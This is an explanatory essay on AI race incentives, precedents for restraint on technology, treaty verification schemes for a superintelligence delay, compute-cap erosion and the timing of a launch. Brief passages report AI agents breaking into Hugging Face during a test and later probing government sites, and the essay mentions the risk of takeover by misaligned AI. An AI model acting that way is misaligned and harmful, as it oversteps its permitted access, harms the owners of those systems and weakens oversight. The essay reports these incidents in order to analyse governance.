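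Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, thinks the danger of extinction can change countries' incentives to race for superintelligence. In his example, a country expects a 50 per cent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60 per cent chance if its rival does. If humanity survives, whichever country was first leads the world order. If neither rushes, the eventual risk of extinction is 10 per cent and the world order is somewhere between the two.

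Carlsmith did not put a value on these world orders. Suppose that the country values its own at 1, the rival's at 0.4, the one in between at 0.7 and extinction at 0, and that each side is equally likely to finish first if both rush. Its expected payoffs are:

| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country waits | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Country rushes | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The country should now wait if its rival waits, and rush if its rival rushes. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. If the rival sees the game in the same way, either waiting or rushing is stable once both sides expect it. On these figures, the country should wait if it thinks its rival is at least 57 per cent likely to wait.

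Small changes can upset this balance. If the country values the rival's world order at less than about a ninth of its own, it should rush even when the rival waits, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. The same happens if waiting lowers the risk of extinction only to 30 per cent. But if rushing carried a penalty greater than 0.17, waiting would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Carlsmith adds that a government that does not believe in the danger might rush anyway, and might not even want an agreement for everyone to slow down.

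Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and think each side can influence the other. Two leaders of AI companies have described their own position similarly. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said he thought so. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

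The economists Fudenberg and Koh modelled a race between two firms that advance until they choose to stop, and cannot start again. If each sees at once when the other stops, and both know that they are rational, the race ends at a definite point, because a firm that stops can count on its rival to follow. If each learns that the other has stopped only after a long enough delay, both may race until disaster. In a version where each firm suspects its rival may never stop, they race to disaster whenever trust is low enough. Fudenberg and Koh's other model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms slow down and speed up again. Greater danger and faster safety research both favour restraint. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks an understanding can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

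Information therefore helps in these models, although it hurts in the race that Armstrong and colleagues described. In that race, teams learn how strong their rivals are and then choose once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what their rivals have done and can still respond. An inspection scheme would help if it promptly revealed whether a rival had stopped, without showing how close that rival was to winning.

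Real people may race for other reasons. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid better. Unsafe choices added to the player's own risk, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, and attitudes to risk alone did not explain them. But players did not share the risk, so the experiment did not test whether people hold back from a common danger.

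### The case that restraint is possible

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that people who fear someone will build a machine that destroys humanity should at least consider preventing it, rather than only trying to build a safer one first. Grace complained that researchers are enthusiastic about enormous technical problems but give up on coordinating people because it is difficult. She also pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies out of caution. For example, American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

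AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* collects cases in which concern about harm to others outweighed a strong incentive to pursue a technology. One is geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate, which the group values at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2022), in *Paths Untaken*, gives a longer list of abandoned technologies. Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. Maas argues that people underestimate how common such decisions are because they remember the weapons states built better than the ones states abandoned. Later observers may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

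However, his list includes many cases that did not involve deliberate restraint. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Conflicts of interest among officials stopped the development of hovertrains in France. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing, which seems more like a funder's response to stalled research than deliberate restraint. These cases show that people do not always build what they can, but a government cannot rely on misunderstandings and quarrels to hold back a technology.

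In *Close the Gates* (2024), the physicist Anthony Aguirre gave a more specific reason for hope. The only known way to build superhuman general AI requires enormous computations, so for now people can avoid building it by not running them. Aguirre compared computation on this scale to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Only ASML makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and TSMC makes nearly all of those chips. By his estimate, a top consumer graphics card would take over 1,000 years to complete a training run about half the size of GPT-4's. A group that could link several thousand cards efficiently might do it in months, but it would have to buy and power them without anyone noticing.

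Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about regulation within one country. A regulator can certify aircraft without building any, and it could similarly approve or refuse a company's next step in AI. No equivalent authority exists between countries. A developer with a lead can also slow down on its own, but only while the lead lasts. Rogers had assumed that the lead would be very short. Carlsmith thinks governments may become much more willing to act once AI visibly changes people's lives, and he cites the Allies' effort in the Second World War as an example of what governments can do.

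### Four precedents

In July 1974 a committee of American molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with *recombinant DNA*, genetic material combined from different sources. Some members had helped to invent the method of making it. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California, where they agreed to resume most of the work under safety precautions and to keep the most dangerous experiments off limits. The pause had lasted about seven months, and no breach of it came to light. But in 1977 researchers in San Francisco broke the later rules. While competing to clone the insulin gene, they used a piece of bacterial DNA that the American authorities had not yet certified. They destroyed the results, and the journal *Science* reported the breach that autumn.

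The biologists knew one another, depended on the same funders and expected to resume within months. Their example is good evidence that a small profession can pause briefly, but little evidence about whether a pause could last for decades.

Biological weapons were a much harder test. The United States renounced them in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty but secretly expanded its programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. Proof began to come in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the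 programme in 1992.

The Americans could hold back because they had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, yet it cheated. Some of its officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and this kind of mistrust makes cooperation fail in a stag hunt.

*Germline editing*, a change to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit, doesn't require a large laboratory or budget. Many countries forbid its use in pregnancies, and in 2015 the organisers of an international summit said such use would be irresponsible until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway, and twin girls were born in 2018. The journalist Antonio Regalado found the trial in a Chinese registry that November and published the story, and He Jiankui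 then announced the births. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A third child was also born from his experiment, but by the end of 2025 there were no confirmed births from anyone else's.

Thousands of laboratories have the basic skills for germline editing, so Vinge's "someone else" certainly existed in this case. Scientists held back anyway, with one known exception. The gains were modest, since most couples at risk of passing on a disease can avoid it by testing embryos, and a scientist who wants credit has to reveal the work. An AI company, by contrast, could profit from a system it kept secret.

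Nuclear weapons offered very large gains. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all had the bomb by 1964. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, bars other states that join from acquiring it. Maas reports that states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered, although including those they only considered makes the record look better. South Africa even dismantled six finished weapons.

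Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Iraq broke the Non-Proliferation Treaty in secret, and inspectors learned the scale of its programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1992 inspectors' samples suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, so detection was not enough to stop it.

### Which conditions hold for AI

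Restraint was easier in these cases when few actors were capable, the work needed costly and visible materials, cheating brought modest gains, and people agreed about the harm. No case fully met all four conditions. Germline editing was cheap and easy to hide, but people had little to gain from it and widely condemned it. States had much to gain from nuclear weapons, but uranium enrichment and plutonium production require large plants.

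| | Few capable actors | Costly, visible inputs | Modest gains from cheating | Shared belief in the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Yes | Partly | Yes, for some months | Yes, among researchers |
| Biological weapons | No | No | Disputed | Partly |
| Germline editing | No | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly |
| AI in 2002 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |
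| AI in 2026 | Yes, at the frontier | Chips yes, ideas no | No | Partly |

In 2002 few people outside the mailing lists believed in the danger. Nobody knew what building a human-level AI would require, so a treaty would have had nothing definite to restrict.

By 2026 the first two conditions had become much more favourable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Very few of the programmes that wanted to build it could afford the largest training runs. But better methods reduce the computing power a project needs, and Carlsmith points out that research on methods is much harder for governments to monitor than data centres are.

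The gains from cheating are the main obstacle. Maas observes that states found it easier to give up technologies that took many steps to build, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing along the way. AI companies can sell each improved model, so they have a reason to take each step even if they doubt they will reach superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner of a race could dominate everyone else. If governments shared that doubt, they would have less reason to race, but companies could still profit from selling better models.

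More people now believe in the harm, but there is still no general agreement about it. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to support developing tools for pacing advanced AI. They also cite critics who think government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies.

AI in 2026 resembles nuclear weapons more than germline editing, since the gains are large but the equipment is visible. This gives some hope of keeping the number of competitors small, but less of stopping the leaders. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the states that were ahead kept their weapons and the others were asked to forgo them, whereas delaying superintelligence would require the most restraint from whoever is ahead.

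### What the public wants

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Aguirre co-founded, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who had advised Presidents Obama and Biden. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year.

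The institute also commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults, in which 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent wanted development to go as fast as possible. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80 per cent of Americans preferred rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. Both surveys predate the companies' own calls in 2026 for a slowdown, so opinion may have changed.

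The 64 per cent combines people who would accept superintelligence after a safety test with people who never want it, and the two groups might disagree about when a delay should end. Neither result shows how many respondents would change their vote over the issue, or whether they would still favour waiting if they heard that a rival country had not waited. A majority can give politicians a reason to negotiate, but in the stag hunt each government also needs to know what the other side will do, and neither survey included anyone in China.

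## How a delay would be enforced and how long it could last

A government willing to wait needs a way to know that its rivals are waiting too. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would let governments check this. They belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Their treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. Plan A, the scenario that AI Futures Project published in July 2026, delays superintelligence until 2040 but allows weaker systems to keep improving.

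Both proposals begin with a deal between the United States and China, and both rely on the largest training runs needing thousands of specialised chips. Officials would count these chips, register the buildings that house them, limit the computation in a training run, inspect what the chips are doing, and punish anyone who breaks the rules.

### Counting the chips

Both plans measure computing power in H100s, after an AI chip made by Nvidia. A chip that works twice as fast counts as two.

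New chips are easier to count than existing ones. Under MIRI's treaty, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through testing and assembly to a registered data centre. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies make most of the memory that AI chips need. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The main complication is China's own chip industry, which already makes some notable AI chips.

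Governments would combine intelligence work with ordinary policing to find the chips that people already own. A data centre with 100,000 H100s takes up so much space and draws so much power that its owner can hardly hide it, and intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. At that scale, officials would have to rely on sales records, compulsory reporting and interviews with people who build data centres.

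Smuggling is the most obvious way the chip count could fail. Smugglers keep no customer lists, and an owner can report a chip as broken and then sell it. The treaty therefore counts a broken chip as working until officials have supervised its destruction. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) recounts that, in Plan A's scenario, investigators cannot trace the final location of about 1 per cent of computing power. Satellite images later reveal half of it, and both governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward about the rest. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, puts the untraced share at 1.5 per cent in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

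Even 1 per cent may be too much, because the danger comes from the absolute number of hidden chips rather than their share of the total, as Scher and colleagues point out. By Hamamoto's figures, 2,800 H100s are 0.001 per cent of the world's AI computing power in the scenario, so 1 per cent is about 2.8 million H100s. If somebody could run all of them together, they would take about six minutes to pass the limit that MIRI's treaty sets for a single training run. Hidden chips would probably be scattered, which would make them much less useful. According to Alexander, AI Futures Project calculates that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from 1.5 per cent. Plan A therefore treats hidden chips as a limit on how long the delay can last, whereas MIRI's treaty tries to leave no large stock unmonitored.

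### Registering the data centres

MIRI's treaty would require anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100s to keep it in a registered facility. A cluster means chips that share a site or a fast connection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would be affected. Governments would have 120 days to find and list every such cluster, and would then have to update the list at least every 90 days. They would also have to give two weeks' notice before anyone moved AI chips. Companies would still own their chips, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely.

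A new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would coordinate the checks. The United States and China would also each run their own, because neither would trust the other's word or rely entirely on the agency.

Plan A starts with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100s, and within a year it accounts for every company with more than about 2,800. MIRI's limit is 175 times lower than the second figure, which leaves less room for a secret project but gives inspectors many more places to check.

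A government could leave a facility off the register. To deal with this, the treaty allows *challenge inspections*, which are visits to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. However, the treaty's Executive Council must first approve each visit unanimously, and its initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The other country would then have no right to enter the building. The veto would look suspicious, though, and the other country could still use satellites, spies and any whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum.

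### Capping the compute

The compute cap in MIRI's treaty limits the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

| Training run | Rule under MIRI's treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | Developers need no approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Developers need approval and accept monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

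Many developers had already used more computation than the cap allows. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by the middle of 2025. People could keep using those models. The treaty separately limits further training of them because developers have published many of the models and nobody can recall the copies.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore limit how much computation goes into it, and describe their figures as best guesses. Plan A halts all new training for most of its first year, after which the two governments set a ceiling on capability and raise it together. Developers might not discover that a model exceeds the ceiling until they have trained it, so this approach is safer if each new model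 is only slightly better than the last.

The cap and the limit on unregistered chips support each other. An unregistered cluster of sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the monitored range, which starts at 10²² operations, and about two years to reach the prohibited range, which starts at 10²⁴.

A cheat might avoid the wait by spreading training over many sites. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s would cost about $50 million, and if they worked together perfectly, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a week. With 2025 methods, they would lose most of this speed because chips must exchange large amounts of data during training and ordinary internet connections are too slow. Better methods could remove this obstacle, so MIRI's treaty also restricts research on training models across scattered sites.

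### Inspecting training runs

Before a monitored run could begin, the developer would have to show officials the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China would visit the site, and the run could start only if both approved it in writing. The inspectors would check that the run used only methods on an approved list, and they could not take any data away. The agency could order a pause if the model began to show worrying abilities.

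Most registered chips would be running older models rather than training new ones, and inspectors would have to check this. They could measure power use, heat and network traffic, or rerun a sample of an operator's declared work and compare the results. Training with current methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could also require slow cables. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

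Monitoring devices built into the chips could eventually replace many of these visits. Scher and colleagues think secure versions are two to five years away, while Alexander expects the equipment for Plan A to take one or two years. Military sites are harder to monitor. The treaty permits lighter checks at sensitive facilities because no government would want foreign inspectors to see its secrets, but these are also natural places to hide a forbidden project.

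A more basic weakness has grown since Scher and colleagues wrote the treaty. In 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on preventing new training. By late 2026 METR was tentatively attributing most of Anthropic's speed-up to help from AI. If existing models can find better training methods, inspectors would need to know what people are using those models to do. Scher and colleagues warned that such checks would become harder as AI improved, and might become impossible.

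Officials would have to monitor people too, since the treaty restricts research that makes advanced AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. Officials would interview these researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. They would have a good chance of noticing a large secret team, but might easily miss a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers.

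### Penalising breaches

Each country would punish violations by its own companies and researchers under its own laws. If one government suspected another of a breach, the accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council could then demand extra monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend that members take action to stop the work.

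These decisions also need unanimity. The Council could act against a small country, but not against the United States or China, because each could veto any measure against itself. The main restraint on the two countries most able to build superintelligence would be each one's fear of what the other might do on its own.

Plan A tries to make that fear more dependable through what AI Futures Project calls *mutually assured compute destruction*. China would build new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese machines, and China would destroy them to prevent their capture. The roles would be reversed in Mongolia. A government that openly broke the deal would therefore expect to lose much of its computing power.

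The scheme would do little to punish undetected breaches. It also requires both governments to place some of their most valuable equipment within reach of a rival's armed forces. A government that would agree to this may already trust its rival more than the plan assumes.

### Where the two plans disagree

| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | The United States and China lead, and every country is meant to join | The United States and China agree in 2029, and most countries join that year |
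| Smallest holding on the register | Just over 16 H100s | About 2,800 H100s |
| Limit on training | 10²⁴ operations | A halt, then a rising ceiling, then a second pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts |
| Research | Restricts work that makes advanced AI more capable or cheaper to train | Publishes almost all of it, but discourages breakthroughs in method |
| Duration | Until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially decades | About eleven years, to 2040 |

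The two groups disagree most about research. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project, said companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. That would let outsiders check their work. Plan A would also steer developers towards larger machines and away from cleverer methods, because a government cannot take back a leaked idea the way it can switch off a data centre.

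In the discussion that followed AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that researchers might find and publish a method so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. He wanted security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge. Someone replied that this would have some benefits, but that the public would find it harder to judge the risks of AI if researchers could not speak freely. Another participant pointed out that secrecy would not solve the problem of enforcement, because if the American and Chinese governments both knew of such a method, each could use it without the other noticing.

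Other critics doubt that the two countries would sign. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a common danger does not decide which country keeps the technological lead. Plan A gives Chinese companies access to research and time to catch up, which might persuade Beijing but would probably make the deal unacceptable in Washington. If the United States kept a decisive lead, Beijing would see the agreement as a way to contain China. Better inspection cannot settle this dispute, because both sides could be honest and still want different terms.

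Several readers of Plan A objected to the monitoring itself, comparing its chip rules to a "global panopticon", according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse such powers, but note that American regulators already station two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. The comparison with nuclear plants fits data centres better than researchers, whose conversations and careers would also come under scrutiny.

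Neither group expects its plan to be adopted soon. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and they suggest starting with smaller steps. Five of Plan A's authors put the chance that governments will carry it out at 3 to 15 per cent. They think the most likely outcome, at 25 to 50 per cent, is a race at nearly full speed. Eli Lifland, one of the five, estimates that Plan A would give humanity a 72 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, compared with 25 per cent in a race. He has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than racing.

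### How a cap erodes

A compute cap becomes less effective over time, even if everyone obeys it. It limits the number of operations in a training run, but as researchers improve their methods, they need fewer operations to reach the same capability. This improvement in *algorithmic efficiency* will eventually allow someone to train a dangerous system without exceeding the cap.

Suppose that such a system needs 1,000 times the capped compute today, and that efficiency improves *g*-fold each year. After *t* years, the system needs only 1,000/*g*ᵗ times the cap. The cap stops working when this ratio falls to 1, which happens after

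*t* = ln(1,000)/ln(*g*) years.

Scher and colleagues take their rate of 3 from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of how quickly AI methods had improved. The other rates in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer depends on the pace of research.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Years until the cap fails |
|---|---|
| 1.26-fold | 30 |
| 1.73-fold | 12.6 |
| 3-fold | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | 3.9 |
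| 9-fold | 3.1 |
| 16-fold | 2.5 |

The faster rates are plausible if AI accelerates its own development. METR found that the pace of Anthropic's overall progress had doubled. If methods also improved at twice their historical pace, researchers would make two years of progress in one, a ninefold improvement in efficiency. However, efficiency gains may have sped up by more or less than overall progress.

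The starting figure of 1,000 is also a guess, since nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need. At threefold progress a year, each factor of ten adds or removes 2.1 years. The cap lasts 4.2 years if the true figure is 100 and 8.4 years if it is 10,000.

Progress is also uneven. The *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computation 7.2-fold by itself, according to the same study by Ho and colleagues. That equals almost two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery during a delay would reduce the time the cap lasts from 6.3 years to about 4.5, perhaps before any inspector knew of the discovery.

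Erosion also affects the register. If 16 H100s are the largest cluster a government can safely ignore today, threefold annual progress would reduce the safe number to about five after one year and two after two years. After three years, a single H100 would be too many. Officials could keep lowering the limit, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

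This is why they want to restrict research, even though they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". To make a thousandfold margin last for 30 years, governments would have to hold the improvement in efficiency to about 26 per cent a year. To slow progress, the treaty would bar researchers from publishing or teaching prohibited methods, funders from paying for them, and developers from using new methods in monitored runs. Halving the pace of progress would double the life of the cap, so governments would not have to stop every discovery. But AI methods that do not depend on large amounts of computation could make the cap irrelevant, so the treaty also restricts research outside today's approach.

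Officials can also lower the cap as methods improve. If methods kept improving at the historical rate, a tenfold cut would add 2.1 years to the delay. The head of the Coalition Technical Body could make an urgent change immediately, but it would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it.

### Who joins, and when a deal would break down

The delay would be much shorter if only some countries took part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they might gain a couple of years before somebody else caught up. These are estimates of the time needed to match today's most advanced systems, and nobody knows how much longer it would take to build superintelligence.

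*Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that inspections would not work indefinitely. They expect that researchers would eventually find much more efficient methods, or that a rogue group would get around the ban. They hope to gain several decades and use them to make people more intelligent, which was also one of Yudkowsky's backup plans in 2002.

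Alexander expects less time, mainly because agreements between rivals tend to collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. He concludes that governments should get what they want from a deal on AI within a decade or two. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, another commenter suggested restricting the supply of chips instead of trying to stop progress in methods. He guessed, without giving a calculation, that this alone could often delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. The estimate would make sense if researchers need large experiments to discover better methods, since a shortage of chips would then slow *g* as well.

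### Hardware overhang

A delay might also make the period after it more dangerous. If manufacturers keep making better chips while a cap prevents developers from using them for training, unused capacity builds up, which is called a *hardware overhang*. When the cap ends, developers could make several years' progress almost at once. Carlsmith lists overhangs among the ways restraint could do harm, because society would have had no chance to adapt to the intermediate steps.

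If chips double in performance per dollar every eighteen months, a dollar buys about 100 times as much computation after ten years. If methods also improve threefold a year, developers would by then need only about 1/59,000 as much computation for the same result. Better methods would account for most of the combined gain, so limiting chips alone would not prevent most of it.

MIRI's treaty addresses both causes. It restricts research on more efficient methods and better chips, and lets the Executive Council limit how many AI chips factories make each year. Chip production might fall somewhat without a treaty, because customers would buy fewer new chips if they could not use them to train better models. But they would still want chips to run the models they already had, so production would probably continue.

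Governments could also remove the limits gradually. If they raised the cap tenfold, examined the new systems and then raised it again, developers could not use all the stored capacity at once. This would work only if governments chose when to end the delay. If a treaty collapsed during a crisis, every country could start its largest training run on the same day.

Plan A accepts a very large overhang of chips. Its scenario has 60 billion H100s by 2034, more than 200 times as many as when the deal began. AI Futures Project prefers this to an overhang of ideas because people can destroy chips, and the arrangement in Canada and Mongolia is meant to ensure that they would. If one side kept its chips when the deal collapsed, it could move towards superintelligence much faster than anyone could have before the delay.

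A delay may be worthwhile even if it creates an overhang, because without the delay developers would use the same chips and methods as they appeared and would reach a dangerous system sooner. The sudden jump in AI capabilities when the delay ends matters most if a society learns more from living with gradually improving AI than from the extra years of preparation.

### Voluntary delay in 2026

No such treaty existed in 2026, so every delay that year depended on the companies' own decisions. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. On these terms, Anthropic would not have to pause when the race is closest, which is also when a pause would be most useful.

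The companies did stop some work later in the year, after their own systems caused trouble. In July a large group of OpenAI's *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the software platform Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then suspended part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

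In September OpenAI paused again. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. These episodes are good evidence that a laboratory can stop quickly and at considerable expense, but weak evidence that it would stay stopped for years, because each company was responding to a particular failure and decided for itself when to start again.

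On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to taking in outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). These evaluators would do some of the work of a treaty's inspectors, but without a treaty the company decides what they may tell the public. Anthropic, for example, redacted METR's October assessment.

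On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company could satisfy every auditor without slowing the training of its next model.

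The United States and China had taken a first step a few days earlier. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to agree on guidelines for rapid advances in AI and to prepare verification measures. Those measures could take years to develop, so work on them would be useful even before either government decided to slow down.

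By 30 November Amodei was asking for laws rather than promises. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, one of the few delays that year that did not simply follow an accident. At the historical rate, AI methods become about 14 per cent more efficient in six weeks.

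## What a delay costs and what the time could be used for

Anthropic's six-week postponement did very little harm, but many of the people who agreed to a halt of several decades would die before it ended. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. A superintelligence that worked as its makers intended might cure the diseases that kill most of them. Each year of delay may lower the chance of catastrophe, but anyone who dies during that year would miss the benefits of superintelligence.

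### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence to heart surgery. The patient might die on the operating table, but the disease will kill him without the operation. He can wait for a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom takes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and asks when a launch would give them the longest expected lives.

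He assumes that the average person has 40 years left and a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. If a launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If the only choices were to launch today or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the risk of failure. This holds for any risk below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

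These limits apply only if nobody can wait. In the next version of the model people can, and safety research removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it gains more than it loses, so the best moment to launch comes when the two are equal:

*rp* + 1/1,400 = (1 − *p*)/40.

Here *p* is the risk at that moment and *r* is the rate at which it is falling. The first term is the chance of catastrophe that another year of research would remove. The second is the year of ordinary life people would have while waiting, as a fraction of the 1,400 years at stake. The right-hand side is the loss from waiting. One person in 40 dies during the year, and a launch would have saved that person with probability 1 − *p*.

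If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, *r* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, and the equation gives a *p* of 18.6 per cent. The risk takes eight months to fall to this level from 20 per cent, and 9.4 years from 50 per cent.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
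| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The published table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has 14.3 years in the top right corner as well, but Bostrom's formula gives 31.4. Waits are short when research is fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and often short when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Waiting for decades is justified only when the risk is high and falls slowly.

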